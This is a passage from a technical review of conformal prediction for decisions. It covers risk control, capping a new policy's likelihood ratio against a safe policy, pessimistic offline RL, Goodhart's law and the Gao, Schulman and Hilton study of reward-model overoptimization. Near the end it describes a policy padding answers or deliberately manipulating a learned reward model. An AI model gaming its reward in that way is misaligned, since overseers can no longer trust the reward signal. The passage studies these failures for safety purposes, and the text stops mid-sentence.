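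The max-min rule must also select the fixed policy's actions when applied to the final sets, because otherwise the guarantee would be about an action that the agent no longer prefers. To ensure this, PC-RACP includes in the chosen action's set only outcomes with a utility of at least $\hat\theta$, which is the highest level that any action can guarantee at the final price, by the model's estimate. Every other action's set extends down to the estimated level which that action can guarantee, and this is never higher than $\hat\theta$. Calibration can therefore change the guaranteed utility but not the agent's choice of action, even if the calibrated guarantee is poor.

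A learning policy needs new calibration after every update, because the updated policy takes different actions in some contexts and so matches different past cases. The old calibration gives no information about those cases. If the learner looked at the calibration outcomes or the finished prediction sets before changing its policy, the new calibration also needs fresh cases.

New logs may not help, because PC-RACP's policy always takes the same action in a given context. Once it is in use, the logs contain no outcomes for the alternatives. If an update would move some patients from drug A to drug B, no recent case from that group matches the new policy. The operator could avoid this by giving a random 5% of patients the other drug, but each of those cases would then have a weight of 20, and a few of them could determine the result.

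### Simulated decisions and a marketing trial

Zheng and Jin first tested PC-RACP on simulated cases with ten features, three actions and four possible outcomes. Each of 20 runs used 30,000 cases, with 30% for fitting the models, 20% for fixing the policy, 20% for calibration and 30% for testing. If the three actions were equally common in the log, the logged action would match the policy's choice in about 2,000 of the 6,000 calibration cases. The nominal error rate ranged from 2% to 20%. To imitate a realistic log, Zheng and Jin estimated the old policy's probabilities from the data even though they knew the true ones.

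They compared PC-RACP with two other methods. RAC ignored the logged actions and built one prediction set for all three actions. A plug-in method modeled each action's outcomes and chose the action with the best estimated guarantee, without calibration.

PC-RACP's coverage stayed close to the target, while RAC's fell slightly below it. RAC had learned which outcomes occur under the old policy's mixture of actions, but it chose actions in a different mixture. The plug-in method also missed the target coverage, although it used more data to fit its models. PC-RACP had the highest average guaranteed utility at every error rate, and the plug-in method had the lowest. The plug-in method's guarantees were probably low because it applies the full $1-\alpha$ coverage requirement in every context, instead of giving more coverage in contexts where doing so reduces the guaranteed utility little.

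The second test used data from a randomized trial of marketing e-mails, which Kevin Hillstrom published in 2008. It covers 64,000 customers, of whom two thirds received an e-mail. The outcome is whether the customer visited the company's website. Zheng and Jin chose these utilities:

| | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No e-mail | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| E-mail | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A matching case has a weight of 3 if the customer received no e-mail and 1.5 otherwise. Of the 12,800 customers in the calibration part, about 4,300 would match a policy that never sends an e-mail, and about 8,500 would match a policy that always sends one.

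PC-RACP's coverage was again close to the target, and its average guaranteed utility was higher than RAC's throughout. RAC was too cautious this time, with coverage consistently above the target. Zheng and Jin give two reasons for PC-RACP's higher utility. At low error rates, both methods rarely send e-mails, but PC-RACP more often rules out a visit by a customer who gets no e-mail, which raises the guaranteed utility from 0.25 to 0.40. At higher error rates, PC-RACP sends more e-mails than RAC, each with a guaranteed utility of 0.90.

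These tests don't show how much harm the winner's curse does. RAC uses a single set, so the agent has no separate bounds to choose among, and RAC's errors come from using the wrong distribution of outcomes. To isolate the curse, one would calibrate a separate set for each action in the usual way, apply the max-min rule, and compare each action's overall coverage with its coverage when the rule chooses it. Zheng and Jin did not include this comparison.

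### Guarantees that hold on average but fail for one action

Policy-coupled coverage averages over all of the policy's actions, and the e-mail results also show why this is a weakness. If the prediction set for sending an e-mail contains both outcomes, sending guarantees a utility of only 0.10, while not sending guarantees at least 0.25. The max-min rule therefore sends an e-mail only when the set excludes "no visit". In the experiment, almost all the sets for customers who got an e-mail contained only "visit". Such a set is correct exactly when the customer visits, so its coverage among these customers is the share who visit.

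Suppose a customer visits with probability 30% after an e-mail and 10% without one. At each price $\beta$, the method picks the option with the highest score:

| Action | Guaranteed utility | Chance that the guarantee holds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 0.90 | 30% | $0.90+0.3\beta$ |
| No e-mail | 0.40 | 90% | $0.40+0.9\beta$ |
| No e-mail | 0.25 | 100% | $0.25+\beta$ |

For prices between 1/3 and 5/6, the method sends the e-mail and guarantees a utility of 0.90, but this guarantee is false 70% of the time. The e-mail is also worse on average, with an expected utility of 0.34 compared with 0.385 for no e-mail. For prices below 1/3, the method would give the customer an empty set, which never covers anything, but this did not happen in the experiment.

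Overall coverage can still be at least 90% if the company e-mails 14% of its customers and the sets are wrong for 70% of those customers but right for everyone else. Zheng and Jin report coverage only for all customers together, so we can't tell how often the e-mail guarantees failed. Their measure of utility is also the average guarantee, so a guarantee of 0.90 counts in full whether or not the customer visits. Higher values are therefore weak evidence of better decisions.

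Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) address this problem in the simpler setting with one outcome in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*. They require coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for each action, measured only over the cases in which the policy takes that action. They warn that without this requirement, safer decisions elsewhere can hide the risk of an action such as surgery.

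One example is a system that decides whether to recommend a film. Recommending the film has a utility equal to the user's rating minus 3, and not recommending it has a utility of 0. When the system doesn't recommend the film, its prediction set can contain all five possible ratings without changing the guaranteed utility, so the set never has to miss the true rating. All of the errors could therefore fall on recommendations. If the system recommends a film in one case in ten and has a nominal error rate of 5%, half of its recommendations could fall short of their guaranteed utility.

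Calibrating each action's cases separately doesn't solve this, because the sets decide which cases get each action. In the e-mail example, separate calibration at 90% would add "no visit" to the e-mail's set. The e-mail's guaranteed utility would drop to 0.10, so the max-min rule would stop sending it. Those customers would then join the other group and change its calibration too.

Zhu and colleagues' method, AC-RAC, gives each action its own weight on coverage and finds all the weights together. For each possible diagnosis of a new patient, it adds the patient to the calibration data with that diagnosis. It then looks for weights that give the right coverage among each action's cases, and keeps the diagnosis if it falls inside the resulting set. If the cases are exchangeable, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every action.

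There is also an upper limit on coverage, which shows how cautious the sets can become. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, coverage for action $a$ is at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{(n+1)\Pr(\text{the policy takes } a)},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions and 2,000 calibration cases, the last term is 0.4 percentage points for an action that the policy takes half the time. For an action that it takes in 2.7% of cases, the term is 7.4 points. At a target of 95%, the limit is then above 100%, so it doesn't rule out sets that are far too wide.

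Zhu and colleagues tested AC-RAC on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, at a nominal error rate of 5%. Over 40 random seeds, it was the only method with valid coverage for every action. RAC and two standard conformal methods covered some actions too often and others too rarely. AC-RAC also made fewer critical errors, but its guaranteed utility was slightly lower than RAC's. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the other methods never chose it.

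AC-RAC's sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, compared with 3.25 for RAC. A doctor would learn little about the disease from such a set, but it contains the diagnoses for which the chosen action is good enough. In the film test, AC-RAC again had the best coverage for each action and made substantially fewer critical errors, with about the same guaranteed utility as RAC.

Unlike RAC, AC-RAC may make worse decisions than the best policy with the same guarantee. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialized action that is best for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. An ideal policy would use it only for those cases, but a policy that has to choose actions using prediction sets may need wider sets near the boundary and fall back on the default action. AC-RAC also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't solve the e-mail problem.

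### Losses outside the prediction set

The max-min rule does not account for outcomes outside the prediction set. This makes sense for an agent that only wants its bound to hold with probability $1-\alpha$, but not for one that wants a low average cost, because those outcomes may be catastrophic. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the corresponding rule for average cost, again for a single outcome that doesn't depend on the action.

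Suppose all we know is that the outcome lies in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the highest cost of action $a$ for outcomes inside the set, and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the highest outside it. The average cost is at its worst when a share $1-\alpha$ of cases has the worst outcome inside and the rest have the worst outcome outside, unless the worst outcome of all is inside. The highest possible average cost is therefore

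$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a)+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a)\big),$$

and the best action is the one for which this figure is lowest.

Suppose treatment A costs at most 5 inside the set and 100 outside it, while treatment B costs at most 8 inside and 20 outside. The max-min rule picks A. With $\alpha=0.05$, the worst average cost is 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.75 for A and 8 + 0.05 × 12 = 8.6 for B, so the new rule picks B. This rule needs a known limit on costs outside the set, because otherwise the worst average cost could be infinite for every action.

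Wang and Dobriban combine this rule with conformal sets designed for it. In their tests, which included medical diagnosis, this produced fewer critical mistakes than the max-min approach, and the improvement was largest where outcomes outside the set led to very large losses.

The derivation assumes that the set has its stated coverage in every context, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and use sets with ordinary marginal coverage in practice. With such sets, the rule can choose the wrong treatment for some patients. If treatment A's worst cost outside the set were 50 instead of 100, its figure would be 7.25 and the rule would pick A. But for patients whose sets miss the true outcome 30% of the time, the correct figures would be 5 + 0.3 × 45 = 18.5 for A and 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 11.6 for B, so the rule should pick B.

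## Conformal policy control: how far a new policy may leave a safe one

An operator who wants to replace a working policy with a better one needs to know how much harm the new policy will cause on average. Prediction sets for single outcomes don't measure this. Prinster and colleagues' *Conformal Policy Control* lets the operator move part of the way from a safe policy to a new one, and uses data from the safe policy to decide how far.

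Deploying the most aggressive candidate that looks safe would favor policies whose risk the data underestimate, and the effect can be large. Suppose the limit on the violation rate is 20%, and 100 candidates each violate a constraint in 30% of cases. The operator checks each candidate on 50 independent cases and accepts it if it has at most nine violations. A given candidate passes only 4% of the time, but at least one of the 100 passes 98% of the time, so the operator almost always deploys a policy whose risk is 30%.

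### Conformal risk control

The method builds on conformal risk control, which limits the average of any bounded loss, whereas conformal prediction limits only how often a bound fails. The operator has a tuning parameter $\lambda$, where higher values are safer. Each past case $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and $B$ that depends on the setting. The operator picks the lowest $\lambda$ for which

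$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha.$$

The extra $B$ stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown and could be as high as $B$. With 99 calibration cases, $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. If $\lambda$ is the margin and the loss is 1 when a conformal bound fails and 0 when it holds, then at most nine calibration errors may exceed the margin. The smallest margin that meets this limit is the 90th smallest error, which is the margin the ordinary conformal procedure uses. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee then reduces to marginal coverage.

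The proof starts with $\lambda^*$, the lowest setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. This setting doesn't depend on which case is the new one, so the new case's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is at most $\alpha$. The operator replaces the new case's unknown loss with $B$, which is at least as high, and so picks a setting at least as safe as $\lambda^*$. If no case's loss increases as $\lambda$ rises, the operator's expected loss is also at most $\alpha$.

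Many losses both rise and fall as a threshold increases. Suppose a language model's answer to a medical question contains four claims, and a filter removes every claim whose confidence score is below a threshold. Two claims are false, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two are true, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. At a threshold of 0.3 it is 50%, at 0.5 it is 33%, at 0.7 it is 50% again, and at 0.85 it is 100%, because only the false claim with a score of 0.9 remains. Above 0.9 no claims remain, and the loss counts as zero.

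*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, for such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. The 100 candidates are an example of this if we number them as settings 1 to 100 and add a harmless setting at the end as the safest. The rule picks the first setting that passes, which is almost always unsafe, and the average loss is 29.5%.

One fix is to replace each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any safer one. The new loss never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so the guarantee holds. But the answer with four claims would then have a loss of 100% at every threshold up to 0.9, and the operator would have to filter far more than necessary.

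### Searching outward from the safest setting

Prinster and colleagues' generalized conformal risk control searches in the opposite direction. It starts at the safest setting, moves step by step toward more aggressive ones, and stops before the first setting that fails the same test. With the 100 bad candidates, the search leaves the harmless setting only if the candidate next to it passes, which happens 4% of the time, so the average loss is about 1.2%.

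The new search makes the same choice as the old one when every loss moves in one direction. When losses do not, it is at least as cautious, but its average loss can still exceed the limit. Prinster and colleagues show this with three cases, two for calibration and one new. With a limit of 20%, their example has these losses:

| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 30% | 15% | 15% |
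| Second | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Safest | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest possible loss is 30%, so a setting passes if the two calibration losses and another 30% add up to at most 60%. If case 1 is the new one, every setting passes, and the operator picks the most aggressive. If case 2 is new, the search stops at the second setting, and if case 3 is new, it stops at the third. In all three situations the new case loses 30% at the chosen setting, so the average loss is 30% instead of 20%.

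Replacing one case with another completely changes the chosen setting, so the theorem for the generalized method has an extra term. If replacing one case moves the chosen setting by $\epsilon$ on average, and a case's loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of the setting, the expected loss is at most $\alpha+K\epsilon$.

### Other guarantees for losses that move both ways

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original search and ask how much calibration data it needs. In the example with 100 bad candidates, 200 cases instead of 50 would reduce the average loss from 29.5% to below 2%, because an unsafe candidate would hardly ever pass. For $m$ settings and independent cases, they prove that the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most

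$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}},$$

provided the safest setting has an expected loss within the limit. With 100 settings and $B=1$, this is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. An operator can subtract this amount from $\alpha$ in advance, if the safest setting also meets the stricter limit. As with a choice among finitely many conformal models, the number of settings matters only through its logarithm. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the original search can't do better than this rate in general, although another search might.

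Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, starts from stability, as Prinster and colleagues do, but compares two average losses over the $n+1$ cases. In the first, each case's loss is measured at the setting the real method chooses from the other $n$ cases. In the second, every case's loss is measured at a single setting that a reference method chooses from all $n+1$. If the first average exceeds the second by at most $s$ in expectation, and the reference method keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha-s$, the real method keeps it at or below $\alpha$. For losses that only fall as $\lambda$ rises, $s$ is zero, which is why the original guarantee has no extra term.

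When losses change smoothly and their average crosses the limit steeply, the extra term is small. It equals $L/(m(n+1))$, where $L$ is the fastest a single case's loss can change and $m$ is now the slope of the average at the crossing. With $L=5$, $m=1$ and $n=999$ cases, the term is half a percentage point. The average must also stay well above the limit at all more aggressive settings, because otherwise removing one case could move the choice to a distant setting.

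Angelopoulos also considers a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, like an agent that acts alone only when its bound is low. The operator wants at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers to be wrong. The loss for this problem is

$$\mathbf 1\{\text{answers wrongly}\}-\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\text{answers}\}+\alpha,$$

whose expected value is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the error rate among answers is. Let $K$ now be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is missing. The extra term is $2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E[K]/(n+1)$. If $\alpha$ is 10%, $K$ averages 5 and there are 999 cases, it is 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos gives this as the excess error rate among answers, but the definition of the loss requires dividing it by the share of cases that the model answers. If the model answers 20% of cases, the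 excess among those answers could be 4.5 points.

Angelopoulos's theorem allows several tuning parameters, whereas the outward search has one. Prinster and colleagues argue that neither approach is a special case of the other. Their search is more cautious, but it needs a stability condition that is generally easier to satisfy. A larger difference is that all the methods so far tune something, such as a filter, that changes the loss of a past case. Changing the policy leaves the losses of past actions the same and changes only the probability of each action.

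### Capping the likelihood ratio

Let $\pi_0$ be the safe policy and $\pi$ the new one. Prinster and colleagues define a family of policies between them by capping the likelihood ratio at $\beta$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When $\beta$ is very low, the cap applies to every action and the agent follows the safe policy. As $\beta$ rises, the cap applies to fewer actions, until it applies to none and the agent follows the new policy.

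Suppose the safe policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. A violates a constraint in 5% of cases and B in 30%. At $\beta=1$, the cap leaves A at 10% and reduces B from 90% to 10%. After rescaling, each action has a probability of 50%.

| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 or lower (safe policy) | 90% | 10% | 7.5% |
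| 1 | 50% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 21.7% |
| 9 or higher (new policy) | 10% | 90% | 27.5% |

An operator who knew the violation rates and accepted a risk of 20% would set $\beta$ to 1.5. The capped policy then takes B six times as often as the safe policy, because rescaling raises all the probabilities. This makes $\beta$ hard to interpret, so the operator states an acceptable risk instead. Earlier methods also kept a new policy close to a safe one, for example by penalizing the difference between them. However, the operator had to find the right penalty strength by trial and error, which could mean deploying unsafe policies.

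To use the cap, the agent doesn't need to compute the rescaled probabilities. It can draw an action from the new policy and keep it with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\Big),$$

or else draw again. At $\beta=1.5$, it keeps every A and one B in six, so it needs four draws per action on average. A language model can do this with whole answers, as long as the operator can compute each answer's probability under both policies. If the operator later wants a lower risk, the agent can use a lower cap without retraining, at the cost of more computation.

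### Choosing the cap from limited data

The operator usually doesn't know the violation rates and has to estimate them from past cases. If the safe policy produced those cases, each gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\pi^{(\beta)}(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)},$$

which is the same likelihood-ratio weighting as in protein design. A value of $\beta$ passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha.$$

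$w_{\max}$ is the highest weight that any new case could have. The formula assumes that the new case has this weight and the worst possible loss. The operator starts with a very low $\beta$, raises it step by step, and stops before the first value that fails.

Suppose the operator has 200 past cases. In 180 of them the safe policy took A, with nine violations, and in 20 it took B, with six violations. These are exactly the true rates. At $\beta=1.5$, each A case has weight 0.44 and each B case has weight 6. The weighted violation rate is 20%, but the worst-case term raises it to 22.3%, so this cap fails. The highest cap that passes is 1.07, and the capped policy's true risk is 17.9%. With 1,000 cases at the same rates, the worst-case term is smaller, so the highest cap that passes rises to 1.39 and the true risk to 19.5%.

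Chance has a larger effect. Only 20 of the 200 cases give information about B, and 11% of the time they would include three or fewer violations. Every cap would then pass, and the operator would deploy the full new policy, with its risk of 27.5%. By the text's calculation, with the other counts fixed, 42% of operators would deploy a policy whose risk exceeds 20%. Others would see too many violations and be more cautious than necessary. The average risk over all operators is 19.1%.

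Risk can fall as $\beta$ rises. Suppose there is a third action, C, which never violates the constraint, while A violates it 5% of the time and B 50% of the time. The safe policy takes A, B and C with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the new policy with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The new policy's risk is 10.5%, because it mostly takes C, but the risk is above 20% when $\beta$ is between 1.5 and 2.25. The outward search therefore stops at 1.5 and never reaches the new policy, even though that policy is acceptable. An operator who skipped past failures would reach it, but would also accept a more aggressive policy that passed by luck, as with the 100 bad candidates.

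### The theorem and what it assumes

Let $\hat\beta$ be the cap chosen this way. The theorem states that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much $\hat\beta$ changes when one case replaces another. It is the average of the difference between the two caps divided by the smaller one. With a limit of 20% and $B=1$, an $\epsilon$ of 5% gives a guarantee of 24%.

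The extra term arises for the same reason as before. Someone who knew all the cases, including the new one, could find a cap $\beta^*$ such that every fixed cap up to $\beta^*$ keeps the weighted loss within the limit. The worst-case term keeps the operator's cap at or below $\beta^*$. But the operator's cap isn't fixed, because it depends on which case is the new one, and $\epsilon$ limits the error this can cause.

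In the example with 200 cases, replacing one B case that violated the constraint with one that didn't would raise the cap by 56%, from 1.07 to 1.67. With 1,000 cases, the same replacement would raise it by 10%, from 1.39 to 1.53. Most replacements have less effect, but with small samples the guarantee can be well above the stated limit, even when the actual average risk is below that limit.

For filters and other settings that change the loss, the theorem also requires the loss to vary smoothly with the setting, which depends on an environment the operator may not understand. Policy control requires only the policy to vary smoothly with $\beta$, and the cap ensures this. If $\beta$ rises by 10%, no action's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.1. Prinster and colleagues also describe how an operator who knows the smoothness constant can offset the extra term with a stricter level,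 and they say an analogous result holds for policy control.

The other assumptions concern the operator's knowledge and the environment:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most $\alpha$. Any existing policy qualifies if the operator sets $\alpha$ high enough, but the guarantee is then correspondingly weak.
- The operator can compute the probability of each action under every policy involved, and each policy gives at least some probability to every action that another might take.
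- The distribution of contexts stays the same, and so does the relation between actions and losses.
- The calibration cases play no part in training the new policy.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. When only the safe policy produced the calibration cases, the weights are the simple ratios above. After several updates, the cases come from different policies, and the exact weights are as hard to compute as in repeated protein design. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past cases as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate $w_{\max}$ from a sample of actions, and the sample can miss the highest value. Their experiments with changing policies therefore test a faster version of the method that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

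### Filtering false medical claims

The first experiment tests the generalized search with a filter, so the policy doesn't change. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked every claim against a reference answer. The filter removes claims with low confidence scores, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

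Prinster and colleagues compared 200 thresholds at 20 limits on the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. Their method kept the average share at or below every limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more. The first alternative was the repair that replaces each loss with its highest value at any safer setting. The second, Learn Then Test, tests the thresholds statistically and limits the probability of choosing an unsafe one. Learn Then Test removes more claims because this guarantee is stronger.

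The theorem guarantees little here, because an answer's share of false claims jumps whenever the filter removes a claim. The good results are therefore mainly experimental, and a language model, not a doctor, judged which claims were true.

### Choosing data and designing sequences

The second experiment applies policy control to active learning, in which a model chooses the data it will learn from. The three datasets cover robot arm movement, airfoil noise and medical care use. The new policy favors records about which the model is uncertain, and is about 22,000 times as likely to choose the most uncertain record as the least uncertain one. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to violate an artificial constraint, so choosing uncertain records tends to lead to violations.

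With a limit of 20%, policy control kept the violation rate at the target on all three datasets while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control. However, the experiment gave noisier labels to records that violated the constraint, so avoiding those records would itself help lower the error.

The calibration sets were also very small. Each run used about ten records for calibration, a fifth of the 48 it began with. With ten cases and a limit of 20%, even the safe policy passes the test only if at most one case is a violation. Otherwise the agent falls back on the safe policy. These runs show that the method can be useful with little data, but caps chosen from so few cases are likely to be unstable.

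The third experiment is closest to the protein-design problem. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposes changes to sequences of 32 symbols. Artificial test functions that resemble biological sequence design score the results and mark some sequences as infeasible. The researchers produced the safe policy by training the model on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. They then repeatedly trained it to prefer its better proposals.

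Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Policy control kept it close to the chosen limits while the scores still improved. Limits above 60% gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences. Here a violation wastes only one test, but a limit of 60% would be far too high if each violation harmed a patient. Control may not improve scores in problems that need a much lower limit.

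In a further test, Prinster and colleagues added policy control to a standard method for optimization with unknown constraints. They set a 40% limit on violations and tried three settings of how strongly the method favored promising points. At all three settings, violations exceeded the limit without control and stayed well below it with control, and rewards with control were similar or better. The standard method doesn't let its operator set a 40% limit directly, so the operator would have had to keep adjusting the method.

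### An average over actions, contexts and calibration samples

The guarantee limits the policy's average loss, not the risk of any single action. In the two-action example, the policy with a 20% risk takes B in 60% of cases, and B violates the constraint in 30% of those cases. The average is still 20% because A's risk is low. The same can happen across contexts, as with the blood-pressure ranges that are right overall but never for young patients.

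Prinster and colleagues think an average is suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy to a whole population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular context. The guarantee also averages over calibration samples, as marginal coverage does. Seldonian algorithms, another approach to safe learning, instead guarantee with high probability that the policy they return meets its limit. That guarantee protects better against an unlucky sample but is more conservative. Unlike the cap, these algorithms can't make an existing unsafe policy safe by regulating its actions.

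If the contexts change, for instance because a medical assistant starts to receive harder questions, the old calibration may no longer apply, even if the policy stays the same. The operator would then have to recalibrate or accept that the actual risk may differ from the stated risk.

The theorem covers choosing a cap for one new policy, but not choosing among several new policies that each have their own cap. If an operator trains ten policies, calibrates a cap for each on the same cases, and deploys the one with the highest cap, the winner's curse applies again, and the operator needs fresh cases to calibrate that policy's cap.

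## Learned reward and dynamics models: optimizing against an uncertainty penalty

Conformal policy control limits how far a new policy may move from a safe one. Another common safeguard adds a penalty to the predicted cost that the policy minimizes wherever the model seems uncertain, which discourages the policy from taking actions with little data behind them. This works if the penalty is at least as large as the model's error for every action the policy might take. If it isn't, a policy that searches hard for low penalized costs tends to find the actions whose penalty is too small.

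The score often comes from a learned model. A reward model predicts how much people would like an output, such as a chatbot's answer, and cost is the negative of that reward. A dynamics model predicts the state that follows an action, so a policy can train on simulated experience.

### When every bound holds at once

Let $c(a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$, $\hat c(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ the penalty. A pessimistic policy takes the action $s$ with the lowest $\hat c+\Gamma$. Suppose the estimate for every action is within $\Gamma(a)$ of the truth. Then for any alternative $a$,

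$$\begin{aligned}c(s)&\le \hat c(s)+\Gamma(s)\\&\le \hat c(a)+\Gamma(a)\\&\le c(a)+2\Gamma(a).\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the bound for $s$ is true, the second because $s$ has the lowest penalized score, and the third because the estimate for $a$ is at most $\Gamma(a)$ too high. The policy therefore loses at most twice the error width of the best action, however uncertain the other actions are.

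In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed data set without running new experiments. They illustrate the problem with a single decision, where each action's value is estimated by averaging its past outcomes. An action with few past outcomes can have a very good average by chance, and a policy that ignores uncertainty will then choose it.

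Suppose one action has an expected cost of 0 and 100 past outcomes, and nine others each have an expected cost of 1 and one past outcome. The outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1. By the text's calculation, the action with the lowest average cost is one of the nine bad ones 79% of the time. Adding 2.80 standard errors to each average gives ten upper bounds that all hold together with 95% probability. This penalty is 0.28 for the first action and 2.80 for the others, so a policy that picks the lowest bound takes a bad action only about 0.2% of the time. An equal penalty for all ten actions, such as an ordinary conformal margin, would not change which action has the lowest value.

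Most reinforcement learning problems involve a sequence of decisions. Jin and colleagues work backward from the last step and apply the penalty at each one. If all the bounds hold for every state, action and step, the total loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would encounter. The data need to cover only that policy's path. When costs and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues construct a penalty that meets the condition, and they show that no method can do much better in the worst case. In the simplest version, where every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a pair with $N$ past visits.

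Errors can add up over long sequences. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same limit for endless sequences in which later steps count less. If each step counts 1% less than the one before and the width is always $U$, the limit is $200U$. Pessimism also has a drawback even when the bounds are right. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the policy avoids regions with little data even if they contain excellent actions. A policy that could collect new data would instead visit those regions to learn about them.

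### Why conformal bounds don't meet the condition

An ordinary 90% conformal bound holds with 90% probability for a case that was not selected by its bound, but the pessimism inequality requires the bounds for all actions to hold at once. If ten actions have independent 90% bounds, all ten hold only 35% of the time. Dividing the error rate by the number of actions would solve this for ten treatments but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers, and a finite conformal bound at the corrected level would need more calibration cases than that.

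The first and third lines of the proof need different guarantees. The first concerns the action the policy chose, and selection makes that action's bound unreliable. The third concerns the alternative $a$, and if $a$ is a single action fixed in advance, a bound calibrated on that action is enough. Zheng and Jin's policy-coupled coverage establishes the first line for the realized cost, but not the third, so a rejected action could still be much better.

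Jin and colleagues get simultaneous bounds by assuming a linear model with known features. Conformal prediction avoids such assumptions, but covers only cases like those in the calibration data. Many systems use a penalty with neither guarantee, most often the disagreement among several trained models.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection to the real goal:

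- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a good proxy also selects for favorable noise. This is the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: optimization leads to unusual cases, where the relation between proxy and goal is different. The model may have been too simple to capture the relation outside its data, or the relation itself may change there.
- Causal: an action changes the proxy without changing the goal in the expected way. A teacher who raises test scores by altering the grades hasn't taught anyone anything.
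- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Penalizing uncertainty creates a new proxy, which can fail in the same ways. The regressional form occurs whenever the predictions or the penalties contain noise. The extremal form is the main danger for a learned model, because both its predictions and its uncertainty estimates come from past data. The causal form occurs if, for example, a reward model has learned that informative answers tend to be long, and the policy pads its answers. The adversarial form requires another agent, or a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model.

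Regressional and extremal errors require different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional errors as the easiest to handle, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects them. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because the model's behavior on typical cases reveals little about them.

### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimizes a learned reward without an uncertainty penalty. Because human ratings are expensive, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

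They tried two ways of optimizing. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept improving. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's answers have moved from the original ones. The gold reward followed these curves:

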